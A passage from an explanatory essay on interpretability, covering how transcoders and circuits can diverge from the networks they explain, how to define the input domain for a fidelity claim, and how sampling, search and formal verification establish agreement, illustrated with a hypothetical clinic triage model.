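The original model computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for each number in a list, so for −0.4 the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. When the list that starts with three ones made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder gained the extra unit described earlier, which produces all three outputs at once. The transcoder's ordinary units for those three numbers shifted so that they stay off for that list.

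Olah measured how strongly the extra unit had formed but did not measure how the transcoder behaved on new lists. Made-up weights show what can go wrong. Suppose the numbers are never negative. Each of the first three has an ordinary unit that outputs that number minus half the sum of the other two, or zero if the result is negative. The extra unit adds the three numbers, subtracts 2, and sends the result to all three outputs if it is positive.

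| First three numbers | Original model | Made-up transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |

If the first three numbers are rarely active together outside the repeated list, the transcoder fits the training data almost perfectly. It makes errors on combinations that rarely or never appear in the data.

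In Olah's runs, memorisation depended on the product of how often the list recurred and how strongly training penalised active units. So the penalty that makes a transcoder readable also pushes it towards memorisation.

Olah also gives a reason not to expect arbitrary divergence. A transcoder replaces one layer and has to reproduce that layer's true output before the next layer runs. Two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a deep network, because a surrogate that had to match after each of 18 layers would have little room to compute the result in a completely different way. But training enforces the match only on the training inputs. The absolute-value model also has just one layer, and the transcoder still learned a different mechanism for it.

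Builders can look for such cases by comparing slopes as well as outputs. In the original model, raising the first number from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output. With the same change to the repeated list, the made-up transcoder returns 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1, so the wrong mechanism is visible very close to a training example. When Olah added a penalty for differences in slope, the extra unit disappeared, though some ordinary units remained slightly off. He doesn't present this as a full solution. A transcoder can learn units that barely activate but have steep slopes, which satisfies the new penalty without fixing the mechanism. In a real language model, where several features share the same neurons, some slopes are side effects that a good surrogate shouldn't copy.

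### Transcoders that skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder lacks part of the protection that Olah describes, because its features can write directly to later layers. The small logic network mentioned earlier, whose weights the researchers set by hand, shows how this happens. It takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*.

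In the first layer, four neurons compute ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1) and the same two expressions for *c* and *d*. One of the two neurons for *a* and *b* outputs 1 if they differ, and both output 0 if they are equal. A neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs with no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the calculation, but someone who read the transcoder would think that the second layer did nothing with the first layer's results.

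Training favors this solution because it penalizes each active feature but adds little or no penalty when that feature writes to more layers. In one common version, the penalty grows with the square root of the number of layers if the feature writes equally strongly to each. A feature that writes to four layers then gets twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would get four times the penalty.

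If the only possible inputs are the 16 combinations of 1 and −1, the transcoder's outputs match the network's everywhere, so a global claim about outputs is true. The mismatch in mechanism doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those outputs, but it does matter when someone intervenes inside the network or gives it other numbers. For example, a lookup table could recognise each yes-case with a unit such as ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), changing the signs for the other three cases. It gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. But when *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the lookup table outputs 0, while the network outputs 1 because the gap between *a* and *b* is large enough by itself to push the second-layer neuron over its threshold.

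Evidence that this happens in real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, ordinary transcoders applied to a passage from a software licence had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features also worked on other texts. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit in either model, so the cross-layer version could be correct here. But the two surrogates suggest different behaviour on a licence the model has never seen, and their fidelity on familiar text doesn't show which is right.

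### Several perfect subcircuits

An experiment with an even smaller network suggests that there are limits to how far testing on more inputs can settle such disputes. Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was so small that they could list every subcircuit and try each one on all four possible inputs.

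Several subcircuits got all four right. They used different sets of neurons, and the same set could be wired in different ways. Choosing the simplest didn't single one out, because some had the same number of connections in different places.

The researchers then widened the test by adding random noise to the inputs and stretching them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. They did this for two versions of the network, one trained on noisy inputs and the other on almost exact zeros and ones.

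For the version trained with noise, the two leading subcircuits were hard to separate. One matched the network's yes-or-no answers slightly more often under noise, but the other seemed to follow the network's underlying score more closely at (0, 0). The stretched inputs didn't separate them either. For the version trained without noise, the differences were clearer, but one subcircuit did better under noise and another did better on stretched inputs. Under some noise, certain subcircuits gave the right XOR answer where the full network gave the wrong one. This counts as a mismatch for a surrogate, for the same reason as with the one-hot model on deep brackets.

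The two versions probably differ because noisy training examples cover a wider area around the four points. The network trained on them learns something close to the XOR rule across that area, so subcircuits that also approximate the rule stay close to the network. Training without noise determines the network's outputs only at the four points. Its outputs elsewhere are accidental, and there is no particular reason for a subcircuit to match them. This is only one toy network, but it suggests a practical problem with global claims. The clinic's network accepts recipes and strings of random characters, and its labels for these are probably accidental too. A global claim requires the rule list to reproduce those labels, which would take effort and make the rules longer without helping any patient.

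Testing on a larger region also does not establish which subcircuit is right, because two models can give the same outputs throughout any limited region and different outputs just beyond it. Where feasible, a proof that covers the whole input space would rule this out, but it would show only that the outputs match, not that the mechanisms do.

The clinic often doesn't need to know which of several matching rule lists is right. If three different lists all match the network on adult messages in English, any of them will support a claim about the network's labels on those messages. The choice matters only if the developers want to rely on a list for children's messages or use it to change the network.

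### Predicting new behaviour without a surrogate

Knowledge of a network's internals can still help predict what it does on new inputs. The best example uses no surrogate. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

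The researchers then tried strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested. Most of the networks fell into two groups: those that accepted nearly all of these strings and those that mostly rejected them. If we used a network from the first group as a surrogate for one from the second, its fidelity on the familiar kind of string would be at least 98%, since each is wrong on at most 1%. On the new strings, the two would disagree most of the time.

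Yet Li and colleagues could usually tell from the familiar strings which networks would apply the nesting rule to new ones. Networks with attention heads that tracked whether a closing parenthesis came before its partner usually did. This supports the hope that researchers can learn something about how a model will behave on untested inputs by looking inside it.

The study by Li and colleagues gives less support to the idea that a surrogate with the right mechanism will match everywhere. When they disabled the heads, they found that some types had been counteracting the nesting rule, so the presence of these heads was a sign of the rule but not its cause. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was also only weakly related to the effect on new ones. A third, smaller group of networks classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. The researchers suspect that this behavior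 is left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A surrogate could copy everything that affects the output on familiar inputs and still miss such leftover behavior.

Li and colleagues also had to run the networks on the new strings to find out that the attention heads were a reliable sign. Similarly, the clinic's developers may have good reasons to expect the rule list to match on messages about children, but they can't tell how good those reasons are until they compare the two models on some of those messages. If the models match, the developers can add messages about children to the declared domain.

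## Choosing and describing the domain

Before the developers can add children's messages to the domain, they have to describe which ones they tested. They also have to fix their existing description, "messages from adults". They meant it to exclude child patients, but it includes a mother's message about her two-year-old. "Messages about adult patients" expresses what they meant, though it is harder for software to check.

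Builders can draw a domain at any width between a single input and a page of written conditions:

| Type of domain | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|
| One prompt | The message about a stiff neck |
| A neighbourhood | That message and every version with one word changed |
| A dataset | The 10,000 messages from March to May |
| A sorting rule | Messages that fall in a group where tests found a match |
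| Conditions of use | Messages about adult patients, in English, under 300 words |

### One prompt

The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built matched the original on only half of the test prompts. When one transcoder makes an error, later ones receive inputs unlike those in their training data, so the errors can compound.

To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for it. They run the original on the prompt, record its internal values, and then do three things:

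1. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoders, as in the ordinary replacement model.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, at their recorded values. They do the same with the numbers that the model divides by to keep its activations at a steady scale. The ordinary replacement model computes both afresh.
3. At every position and layer, they add an error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoders' output.

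Suppose one number in a layer's output should be 5.0 and the transcoders give 4.2. Adding an error term of 0.8 restores the 5.0, so the next layer receives exactly what it received in the original model. The same correction at every layer makes the final output exact. But the 0.8 is a constant, so on another prompt, where the right value is 3.0 and the transcoders give 3.1, adding it would give 3.9.

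The exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders are good. Transcoders that always output zero would match just as exactly, because the error terms would supply the whole output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms from the original, and compare it to an approximation of a curve that is accurate near one point but less accurate further away.

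The method also doesn't explain the parts of the model it freezes. In one example, the model was given the opening N of the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and completed it with "DAG". The word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" works mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method freezes. A team at Fudan University has since built replacement models that also substitute a readable component for attention, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

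Anyone can check whether an input belongs to a one-prompt domain by comparing its text with the prompt. The domain can be even narrower for image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a model that turns noise into a picture in several steps, and the match holds for one prompt at one step. If the clinic's network were a language model, its developers could use a local replacement model to investigate why it ranked the stiff-neck message last, but they couldn't be certain that what they found applied to the next patient with a stiff neck.

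### A neighbourhood of known inputs

A wider domain includes every input within a set distance of a known one. Hadad and colleagues, for example, prove agreement within such regions around test images. Software can check whether an image is in the domain by subtracting the known image from it and comparing the difference with the set distance.

Distance works less well for text. If the vocabulary has 20,000 words, a 40-word message has about 800,000 versions with one word changed, and patients will send almost none of them. Counting changed words also puts "I have no chest pain" close to "I have bad chest pain" but "my neck is stiff" far from "I can't turn my head". The clinic could measure distance in meaning instead, but then another model would have to judge the meaning, and its mistakes would change which messages fall inside the domain.

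### A dataset

If the domain is literally a dataset, software can check whether a new message is in it, but almost none will be. Developers who declare a dataset as the domain therefore usually mean "messages like these", and the dataset doesn't define which messages are similar enough. If the dataset contains patients' messages from spring and a patient writes about heatstroke in July, one developer might include the new message because it is also short, in English and about an adult, while another might exclude it because nobody wrote about heatstroke in spring.

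The choice of examples also affects the surrogate. A circuit can change when researchers swap a few examples for others that illustrate the same behaviour. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. They run an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the dataset. They include a component in the circuit if nearly all runs select it, and reject it if nearly all leave it out. They make no decision on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

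With 99.9% confidence, none of the decisions would change if somebody added, removed or swapped up to *r* examples in total and repeated the procedure. The number is

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log(*p*), rounded down,

where *τ* is the share of runs that must agree and *p* is the chance of deleting each example in a run. For image classifiers they used *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, which gives 1.17, so *r* = 1. The guarantee covers a single change to a set of 50 images.

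For three language tasks in GPT-2 small, *r* ranged from 8 to 59. The largest values come from deleting 99% of the examples, which leaves an average of one prompt per run, since each task had 100 training prompts. The prompts for each task follow a common template, which probably helps the method find similar circuits from so little data, whereas patients' messages vary much more.

The guarantee covers which components are in the circuit, not whether the circuit matches the network. A method that returned the same useless circuit for every dataset would satisfy it. Anani and colleagues test their circuits mostly for accuracy. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of these images. The researchers count the higher accuracy as better generalisation, and it may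 show that the circuits pick out the right visual features, but the circuits fail badly as surrogates for the network on these photographs. The 94% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, and a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

The clinic's developers could apply the idea by refitting their rule list to random parts of the spring data and keeping only the rules that nearly always appear. The list would then depend less on a handful of messages, but the developers would still have to decide about heatstroke.

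### A rule that sorts inputs

The builder can also use test results to set the boundary, by finding the inputs on which the surrogate matches the network and limiting the claim to those. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) did this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and wanted to know which steps it takes. The model gives the right sum for all 1,000 possible combinations.

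Their surrogates are simple causal models, each with one intermediate value. One adds the first two numbers and then the third. Others start with a different pair or carry one number unchanged until the end. A trivial model adds all three numbers at once, and it always fits because it specifies no intermediate steps.

They score each causal model by interchange-intervention accuracy. First they train a search procedure to find where a layer of the network might store the intermediate value. Then they take two inputs, such as 4 + 2 + 8 and 3 + 5 + 7. If the network adds the first two numbers first, it should store a 6 for the first input and an 8 for the second. Copying the stored value from the second run into the first should therefore change the answer from 14 to 8 + 8 = 16. Accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

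Up to layer 4, the network seems to hold the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it holds only the total. In between, no model except the trivial one fits every input. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divide the inputs at layer 7 among several models:

1. For each model, test every pair of inputs by copying the value in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
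2. Rank the inputs by how many successful pairings they have. Go down the ranking and add each input to the model's group if the group's average score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Let the model with the largest group keep those inputs. Repeat with the inputs that remain until no model can take any more.
4. Give the leftover inputs to the trivial model, which means that they get no explanation.

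In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, the first model covers five inputs with an average score of 0.45. The second model fails on every pair of the remaining three, so together the models explain five of the eight inputs, or 62%.

A higher threshold leaves more inputs unexplained. On the addition task, combinations of models explained more inputs than single models at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, and the advantage disappeared at 0.8. A second task, with 64 true-or-false expressions, gives clearer numbers:

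| Required accuracy | Inputs explained by one model | Inputs explained by a combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% or 88% in the two combinations reported |
| 80% | All | All |

At 80%, the claim covers every input, but one swap in five can fail and the reader doesn't know which inputs to distrust. At 100%, the better combination leaves out 8 of the 64 expressions and is right about every swap within each group. The second result is more useful in a safety argument, provided someone can tell which inputs are in which group.

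A list is enough to describe a domain of 64 expressions or 1,000 sums. The clinic can't list its future messages, so it needs a rule that also classifies new ones. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add such a rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. In one experiment, they had a language model read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answer questions such as "Who filled a cup?", to test whether it finds the answer by remembering the sentence's position. Only 24% of pairs of prompts passed the swap test in both directions. Most of the inputs that did well when paired with one another asked about the first three sentences or the last one.

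They then sorted new prompts in two ways. Swaps within the accepted group succeeded 90% of the time with a rule based only on the sentence's position, and 98% of the time with a classifier that used the network's internal features. A person can apply the rule by reading the prompt, but the classifier requires running part of the network. The clinic could use either if software did the sorting, but the doctor could object to a bad boundary only if she could read it.

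### Conditions of use

Engineers who build automated vehicles face a similar problem, because no vehicle can drive safely everywhere. They write down an operational design domain, the conditions under which they designed the system to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h.

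Shakeri distinguishes the design domain from the operational domain, which contains all the conditions that vehicles could meet. Three types of road, with pedestrians either present or absent, give six combinations, and the design domain in the example allows only one, a motorway without pedestrians. The current operational domain is the set of conditions that the car's sensors measure at a given moment. Software monitors the design domain by checking whether these conditions satisfy every written statement. For the clinic, the operational domain is every message that anyone might send, and the current conditions are the properties of the message that has just arrived.

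A written description of a domain never mentions every condition. Shakeri's basic assumption is permissive, so any value is allowed for a condition the description doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a restrictive description, which includes only what the writer has specified. The clinic's description doesn't mention photographs, so under the permissive reading a message with a photograph of a rash is in the domain, even if the developers tested only plain text. The restrictive reading is safer for a claim that the surrogate matches the network, because it excludes whatever nobody thought about.

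Shared vocabularies make omissions easier to spot. ISO (2023) publishes one for vehicles in its standard 34503, which sets out how to organise and write down operating conditions. OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM (2025), lets software read the design domain from a text file or spreadsheet. It can express inclusions, exclusions and current conditions. Skoglund and colleagues use a programming language made for configuration files. Their template rejects a lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres and requires the writer to choose left-hand or right-hand traffic. They also want every change recorded with its reasons and approvals.

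The clinic could write its domain in the same way:

| Property | Allowed value | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 18 or over | Date of birth in the patient's record |
| Language | English | Language detector |
| Length | Under 300 words | Word count |
| Attachments | None | File check |

Regulators increasingly expect descriptions of the domain. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft emphasised defining the design domain and relied on a safety case to show that the system is safe in its intended use, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

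Written conditions suit people deciding whether to use a system, but they don't show that the surrogate matches the network. A sorting rule starts from inputs where tests found a match, so it can produce a domain with an awkward shape, such as the first three sentences and the last. The clinic's conditions start from its work, and they include untested messages about rare diseases. The developers still have to test for a match inside the boundary, and they may find that the match depends on something missing from the table, such as whether the patient mentions a drug by name.

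### Boundaries that nobody can check

ASAM asks for a description that is "measurable and verifiable". Shakeri points out that a vehicle may have no sensor for some conditions, such as smoke in the air. The clinic has the same problem with age, because the software checks the account holder's date of birth and so accepts a message that a mother sends about her two-year-old from her own account. The developers could require every sender to state who the patient is, or have a nurse check. Otherwise, they can claim a match only for messages from adults' accounts, and they have to test messages about children because that domain includes them.

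Another domain that nobody can check is "messages that the network labels correctly", because when a new message arrives, a nurse can find out whether the label is correct only by assessing the message herself. It also excludes the mislabelled messages, which the doctor most needs to find. The restriction sounds reasonable because it avoids confusing the network's mistakes with flaws in the explanation, and Li, Tan and colleagues restrict their tests to correctly answered inputs for that reason.

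### Boundaries drawn around the failures

Suppose the rule list and the network disagree on 10 of 1,000 test messages, for unrelated reasons. The developers look for a pattern by checking 50 properties, such as whether the message mentions a pet. Each property applies to a tenth of the messages, so the group of messages with that property contains one disagreement on average. But if the properties are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one group contains three or more. The developers could exclude that group and report at most 7 disagreements in 900 messages, or less than 0.8%. On new messages outside the excluded group, the disagreement rate would still be about 1%.

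Some exclusions are justified. In the maternity example, all 10 disagreements fell among the 1% of messages about pregnancy. That would almost never happen by chance, so the developers have good reason to leave pregnancy out until they have a better rule list. They should still test the new boundary on messages they didn't use to draw it, and whoever has authority over the domain should be able to see what the developers removed and why.

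Pîslar and colleagues also choose inputs after seeing the results, but they report what share of inputs their models explain. Readers can then see that 100% accuracy required leaving out an eighth or a quarter of the expressions. If the clinic reports only the disagreement rate after each exclusion, the surrogate will seem to improve even though it hasn't changed.

### Domains too small to be informative

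A narrow domain can make a claim true without making it useful. If the clinic claims a match on the domain "messages that the network labels urgent", a rule list that labels every message urgent will match the network perfectly. The domain "messages on which the two models agree" is worse, because the claim is then true of any two models.

The problem is harder to see in claims about mechanism. In another experiment, Li, Tan and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that stores which language people speak in a city. The swap test succeeded only 14.3% of the time across all cities, but about 98% of the time within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking cities and equally often within a group of English-speaking cities. But if researchers copy the language from Madrid into Bogotá, the right answer is Spanish both before and after, so a swap that changed nothing would also pass. The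 researchers conclude that the part they found doesn't represent language in general, which they couldn't have seen from the 98% figure alone.

To avoid such empty claims, the clinic's domain has to include both messages the network labels urgent and messages it labels routine, preferably with some that are hard to tell apart. It also has to cover enough of the clinic's work. If only 5% of incoming messages meet the domain's conditions, even a surrogate that matches the network perfectly on those messages leaves the nurses without a checked explanation for the other 95%.

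## Establishing agreement inside the domain

Once the developers have written down the domain, they have to show that the rule list and the network agree inside it. The easiest way is to run both models on a random sample of messages from the domain. The hardest is to prove that they agree on every message in it, which so far works only for small networks.

### Random samples

Suppose the developers draw 3,000 spring messages at random, excluding any they used to fit the rule list, and the two models agree on every label. If the true rate of disagreement is *e*, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − *e*)^3,000. This chance is about 5% when *e* is 0.1% and lower when *e* is higher, so the result supports the clinic's claim of at most 0.1% disagreement at 95% confidence. In general, a sample of *n* messages with no disagreements supports a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence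 level.

This test is easy to run because nobody has to work out the right label. The developers only need enough messages, though stricter claims require many more. To support a disagreement rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million.

Each disagreement they find also increases the number needed:

| Disagreements found | Messages needed to support "at most 0.1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
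| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

In the maternity example, the models disagreed on 10 of 10,000 messages, an observed rate of 0.1%. Allowing for sampling error, that result supports only the claim that the true rate is at most 0.17%.

The figures in the table assume that the developers chose the sample size in advance. If they find a disagreement and keep adding messages until the result passes, a bad rule list gets several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%. The figures also assume that the messages are independent. The developers learn little more from six messages by one patient about the same rash than from one.

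The result holds only for the mix of messages the developers sampled. If 1% of spring messages are about pregnancy, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the surrogate and the network agree on all 30, the developers can conclude only that the disagreement rate for that group is at most about 10%. Before the maternity service opens, they could collect 3,000 pregnancy messages and test those separately.

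There is a limit to how much a cleverer test could save. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove that any test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs at least ln(1/*α*)/*D*\* trials on average. Here *α* is the accepted chance of confirming a false claim, and *D*\* is the average evidence per trial against the nearest case in which the claim is false. For a true disagreement rate *r* and a claimed limit *e*,

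*D*\* = *r* ln(*r*/*e*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *e*)].

If the models never disagree, *r* is 0 and *D*\* is about 0.001. With *α* = 5%, the minimum is ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 messages, the same as before. If the true disagreement rate is 0.05%, the minimum rises to about 19,500, and at 0.09% it is about 580,000. Confirming a surrogate that only just satisfies its claim therefore takes a very large number of messages.

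He and colleagues also provide a test that lets the experimenter check the evidence after every trial and stop when there is enough. They used it on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The circuit claims they tested were about small sets of attention heads that carry the answer to a task. Each trial was an interchange intervention, like the swaps in the addition task. The test confirmed 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within a preregistered range for the number of trials. Random trials work on models of this size because they only require running the model. But the claims are about how often the intervention succeeds, so they are still claims about averages.

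The same theory explains why the clinic can't support a claim about mechanism by comparing more labels. He and colleagues built two small networks with different wiring but identical output probabilities for every input. For experiments that only set the input and read the output, *D*\* is zero, so no number of trials can tell the networks apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

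### Searching for disagreements

A random sample mostly contains ordinary messages, on which the network and the rule list are likely to agree. The developers can search for disagreements more directly by writing messages at the edge of a rule. For the rule about chest pain and shortness of breath, they might try "there's a tight band round my ribs and I can't finish a sentence". If the network labels this urgent and no rule matches the wording, they have found a disagreement. They could also have a program change a message word by word, keeping each change that moves the network closer to switching its label while the rule list's label stays the same.

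One disagreement between the surrogate and the network refutes a worst-case claim but not a claim about average agreement. The developers also can't use the search to estimate how often the two disagree in practice. If 40 of 500 specially written messages cause a disagreement, the rate among real patients' messages could still be far below 8%.

A failed search shows developers only that this method found nothing from these starting points in the computing time allowed. The word-by-word program relies on gradual changes, such as an urgency score that drifts towards the threshold. Suppose the network labels every message containing a particular drug code as routine, but its scores are otherwise normal. No gradual change leads the program towards that code, so the program will probably miss it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against the rare misbehaviour that safety teams worry about.

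### The largest box around an input

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use sampling and search to find out how far an explanation of one prediction extends. Their method, Ecertify, suits networks whose inputs are numbers. It starts with an input *x*₀ and a simple explanation of the network's output there, such as a weighted sum of the features. Fidelity at another input *x* is

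*f*(*x*) = 1 − |network's output − explanation's output|.

The task is to find the largest box centred on *x*₀ in which fidelity stays at or above a threshold *θ* for every input. A box of half-width *w* contains every input whose features each lie within *w* of those of *x*₀. Ecertify only needs to query the network, so it also works without access to the weights.

The search might begin with a box of half-width 1. If it finds no violation, it doubles the half-width to 2, and then to 4 if that box also passes. If the box with half-width 4 fails, it tries 3, and keeps halving the gap between the largest half-width that passed and the smallest that failed. After a fixed number of boxes, ten in the experiments, it returns the largest one that passed. It skips space it has already checked, so once the box with half-width 2 has passed, it tests only the part of the box with half-width 4 that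 lies outside the smaller box.

Dhurandhar and colleagues give three strategies for spending the queries on each box:

| Strategy | Where the queries go |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Random points spread evenly over the box |
| Uniform incremental | Clusters around random centres, with more centres and fewer queries per centre in each round |
| Adaptive incremental | Clusters around random centres, repeatedly dropping the half of the centres where fidelity looks best |

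The adaptive strategy is a directed search, since it concentrates on the places where the explanation already does badly.

For the uniform strategy, the chance that the lowest fidelity found is within *ε* of the true minimum is at least

1 − exp(−*Q* × *F*),

where *Q* is the number of queries and *F* is the share of the tested region where fidelity is no more than *ε* above the minimum. The reasoning is the same as for the clinic's 3,000 messages. If 0.1% of the box violates the threshold, one query misses the violation with probability 0.999, and 1,000 queries all miss it with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If 1% of the box violates it, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. The clustered strategies have similar bounds that improve when one of the centres lands near a violation.

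*F* is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled. The estimate may miss a small region of violations that contains none of the sampled points. Ecertify returns a box in which its search found no violation, which supports a worst-case claim only to the extent that any violations take up a reasonable share of the space.

One experiment used an artificial function whose correct half-width is known to be 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features, the correct half-width is 0.1. After 10,000 queries, the uniform and adaptive strategies returned 0.1 on average, and the uniform incremental strategy returned 0.117. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries, all three came within about 10% of the correct value and took between 0.6 and 14 seconds. A general-purpose optimiser that the researchers adapted for comparison took almost five minutes.

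Uniform queries would almost never find the violations in the box with a half-width of 0.117, because they lie in two opposite corners that together make up about one part in 44 million of its volume. By the same calculation, any box with a half-width up to about 0.14 should usually pass a test of 10,000 uniform queries, so it is surprising that the uniform strategy came so close to 0.1. The order in which the algorithm tries different widths may have helped. Violations could also lie in corners with real data, so developers can't count on the same accuracy there.

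The researchers also tested Ecertify on photographs, heart-rhythm records and credit applications, using the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. The strategies mostly found similar half-widths, but the true half-widths are unknown, and all the strategies could be missing the same small regions of low fidelity. LIME's boxes were usually much larger than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the network exactly at the chosen input, but its fidelity drops quickly nearby, whereas LIME may fit the input less well but stay above the threshold over a wider area. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold of 0.75 at the input, so it had no box.

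### Proving agreement over a region

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs with a few calculations. Take Aytekin's squaring network from earlier. Between 0.11 and 0.32 its output is 2.37*x* − 0.50, and between 0.32 and 1 it is 0.55*x* + 0.09. Suppose somebody proposes the single formula 0.6*x* + 0.06 as a surrogate for the whole range, with a tolerance of 0.1. On each piece, the difference between network and surrogate is a straight line, so its extremes are at the ends:

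| Inputs | Network minus surrogate | At the lower end | At the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 1.77*x* − 0.56 | −0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.32 to 1 | −0.05*x* + 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The match holds from 0.32 to 1. On the lower piece, the difference exceeds the tolerance until *x* reaches about 0.26. The claim is therefore true on the domain from about 0.26 to 1.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives a general version of this procedure. The method divides the domain into regions where both models are linear, splitting only when necessary, and either proves that the models are equal or produces an input where they differ. It can also compute the exact region where they differ by more than a set tolerance. A builder could exclude that region from the declared domain without worrying that the disagreement there is due to chance, as it could be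 with the clinic's 50 properties.

As the number of neurons grows, the linear pieces soon become too numerous to check one by one. Verification programs therefore calculate ranges that are certain to contain the outputs for a whole region. If the ranges satisfy the claim, the proof is complete. If they are too wide to decide, the program can split the region and try again. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier is, in effect, searching for a counterexample. Unlike an ordinary search, it proves the claim if it rules out every input in the region. If it runs out of time first, the question stays open.

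A verifier that calculates two models' output ranges separately can fail to show that the models agree, because the ranges don't reflect that both models receive the same input. If a network's output could be anything from 0 to 1 and the surrogate is an exact copy, the verifier can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a technique that tracks the difference between the models layer by layer. For two copies of the same small network, the difference starts at zero and stays at zero, which proves that they are equal.

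### Verified circuits

Hadad and colleagues turn the comparison into a question about one combined network. They copy the network, fix every component outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and connect the original and the copy to the same input. The verifier then has to show that, for every input in the region, the original's and the copy's scores for the correct class differ by no more than *δ*.

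They use this check to build the circuit as well as to test it. They start with the full network and try to remove one component at a time, from the last layers to the first. They remove a component for good only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the network throughout the region, which consists of three test images and all small changes to their pixels. For comparison, they also run the same procedure with a quick check on the three images in place of the proof.

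| Dataset | Parts in the network | Circuit size, quick check | Circuit size, verified | Quick-check circuits that held across the region | Time to build a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
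| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits necessarily held in 100% of cases, because the verifier had approved every removal. They had only a few more parts than the other circuits. The quick check took less than half a second on average. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier reached its 45-second time limit without an answer.

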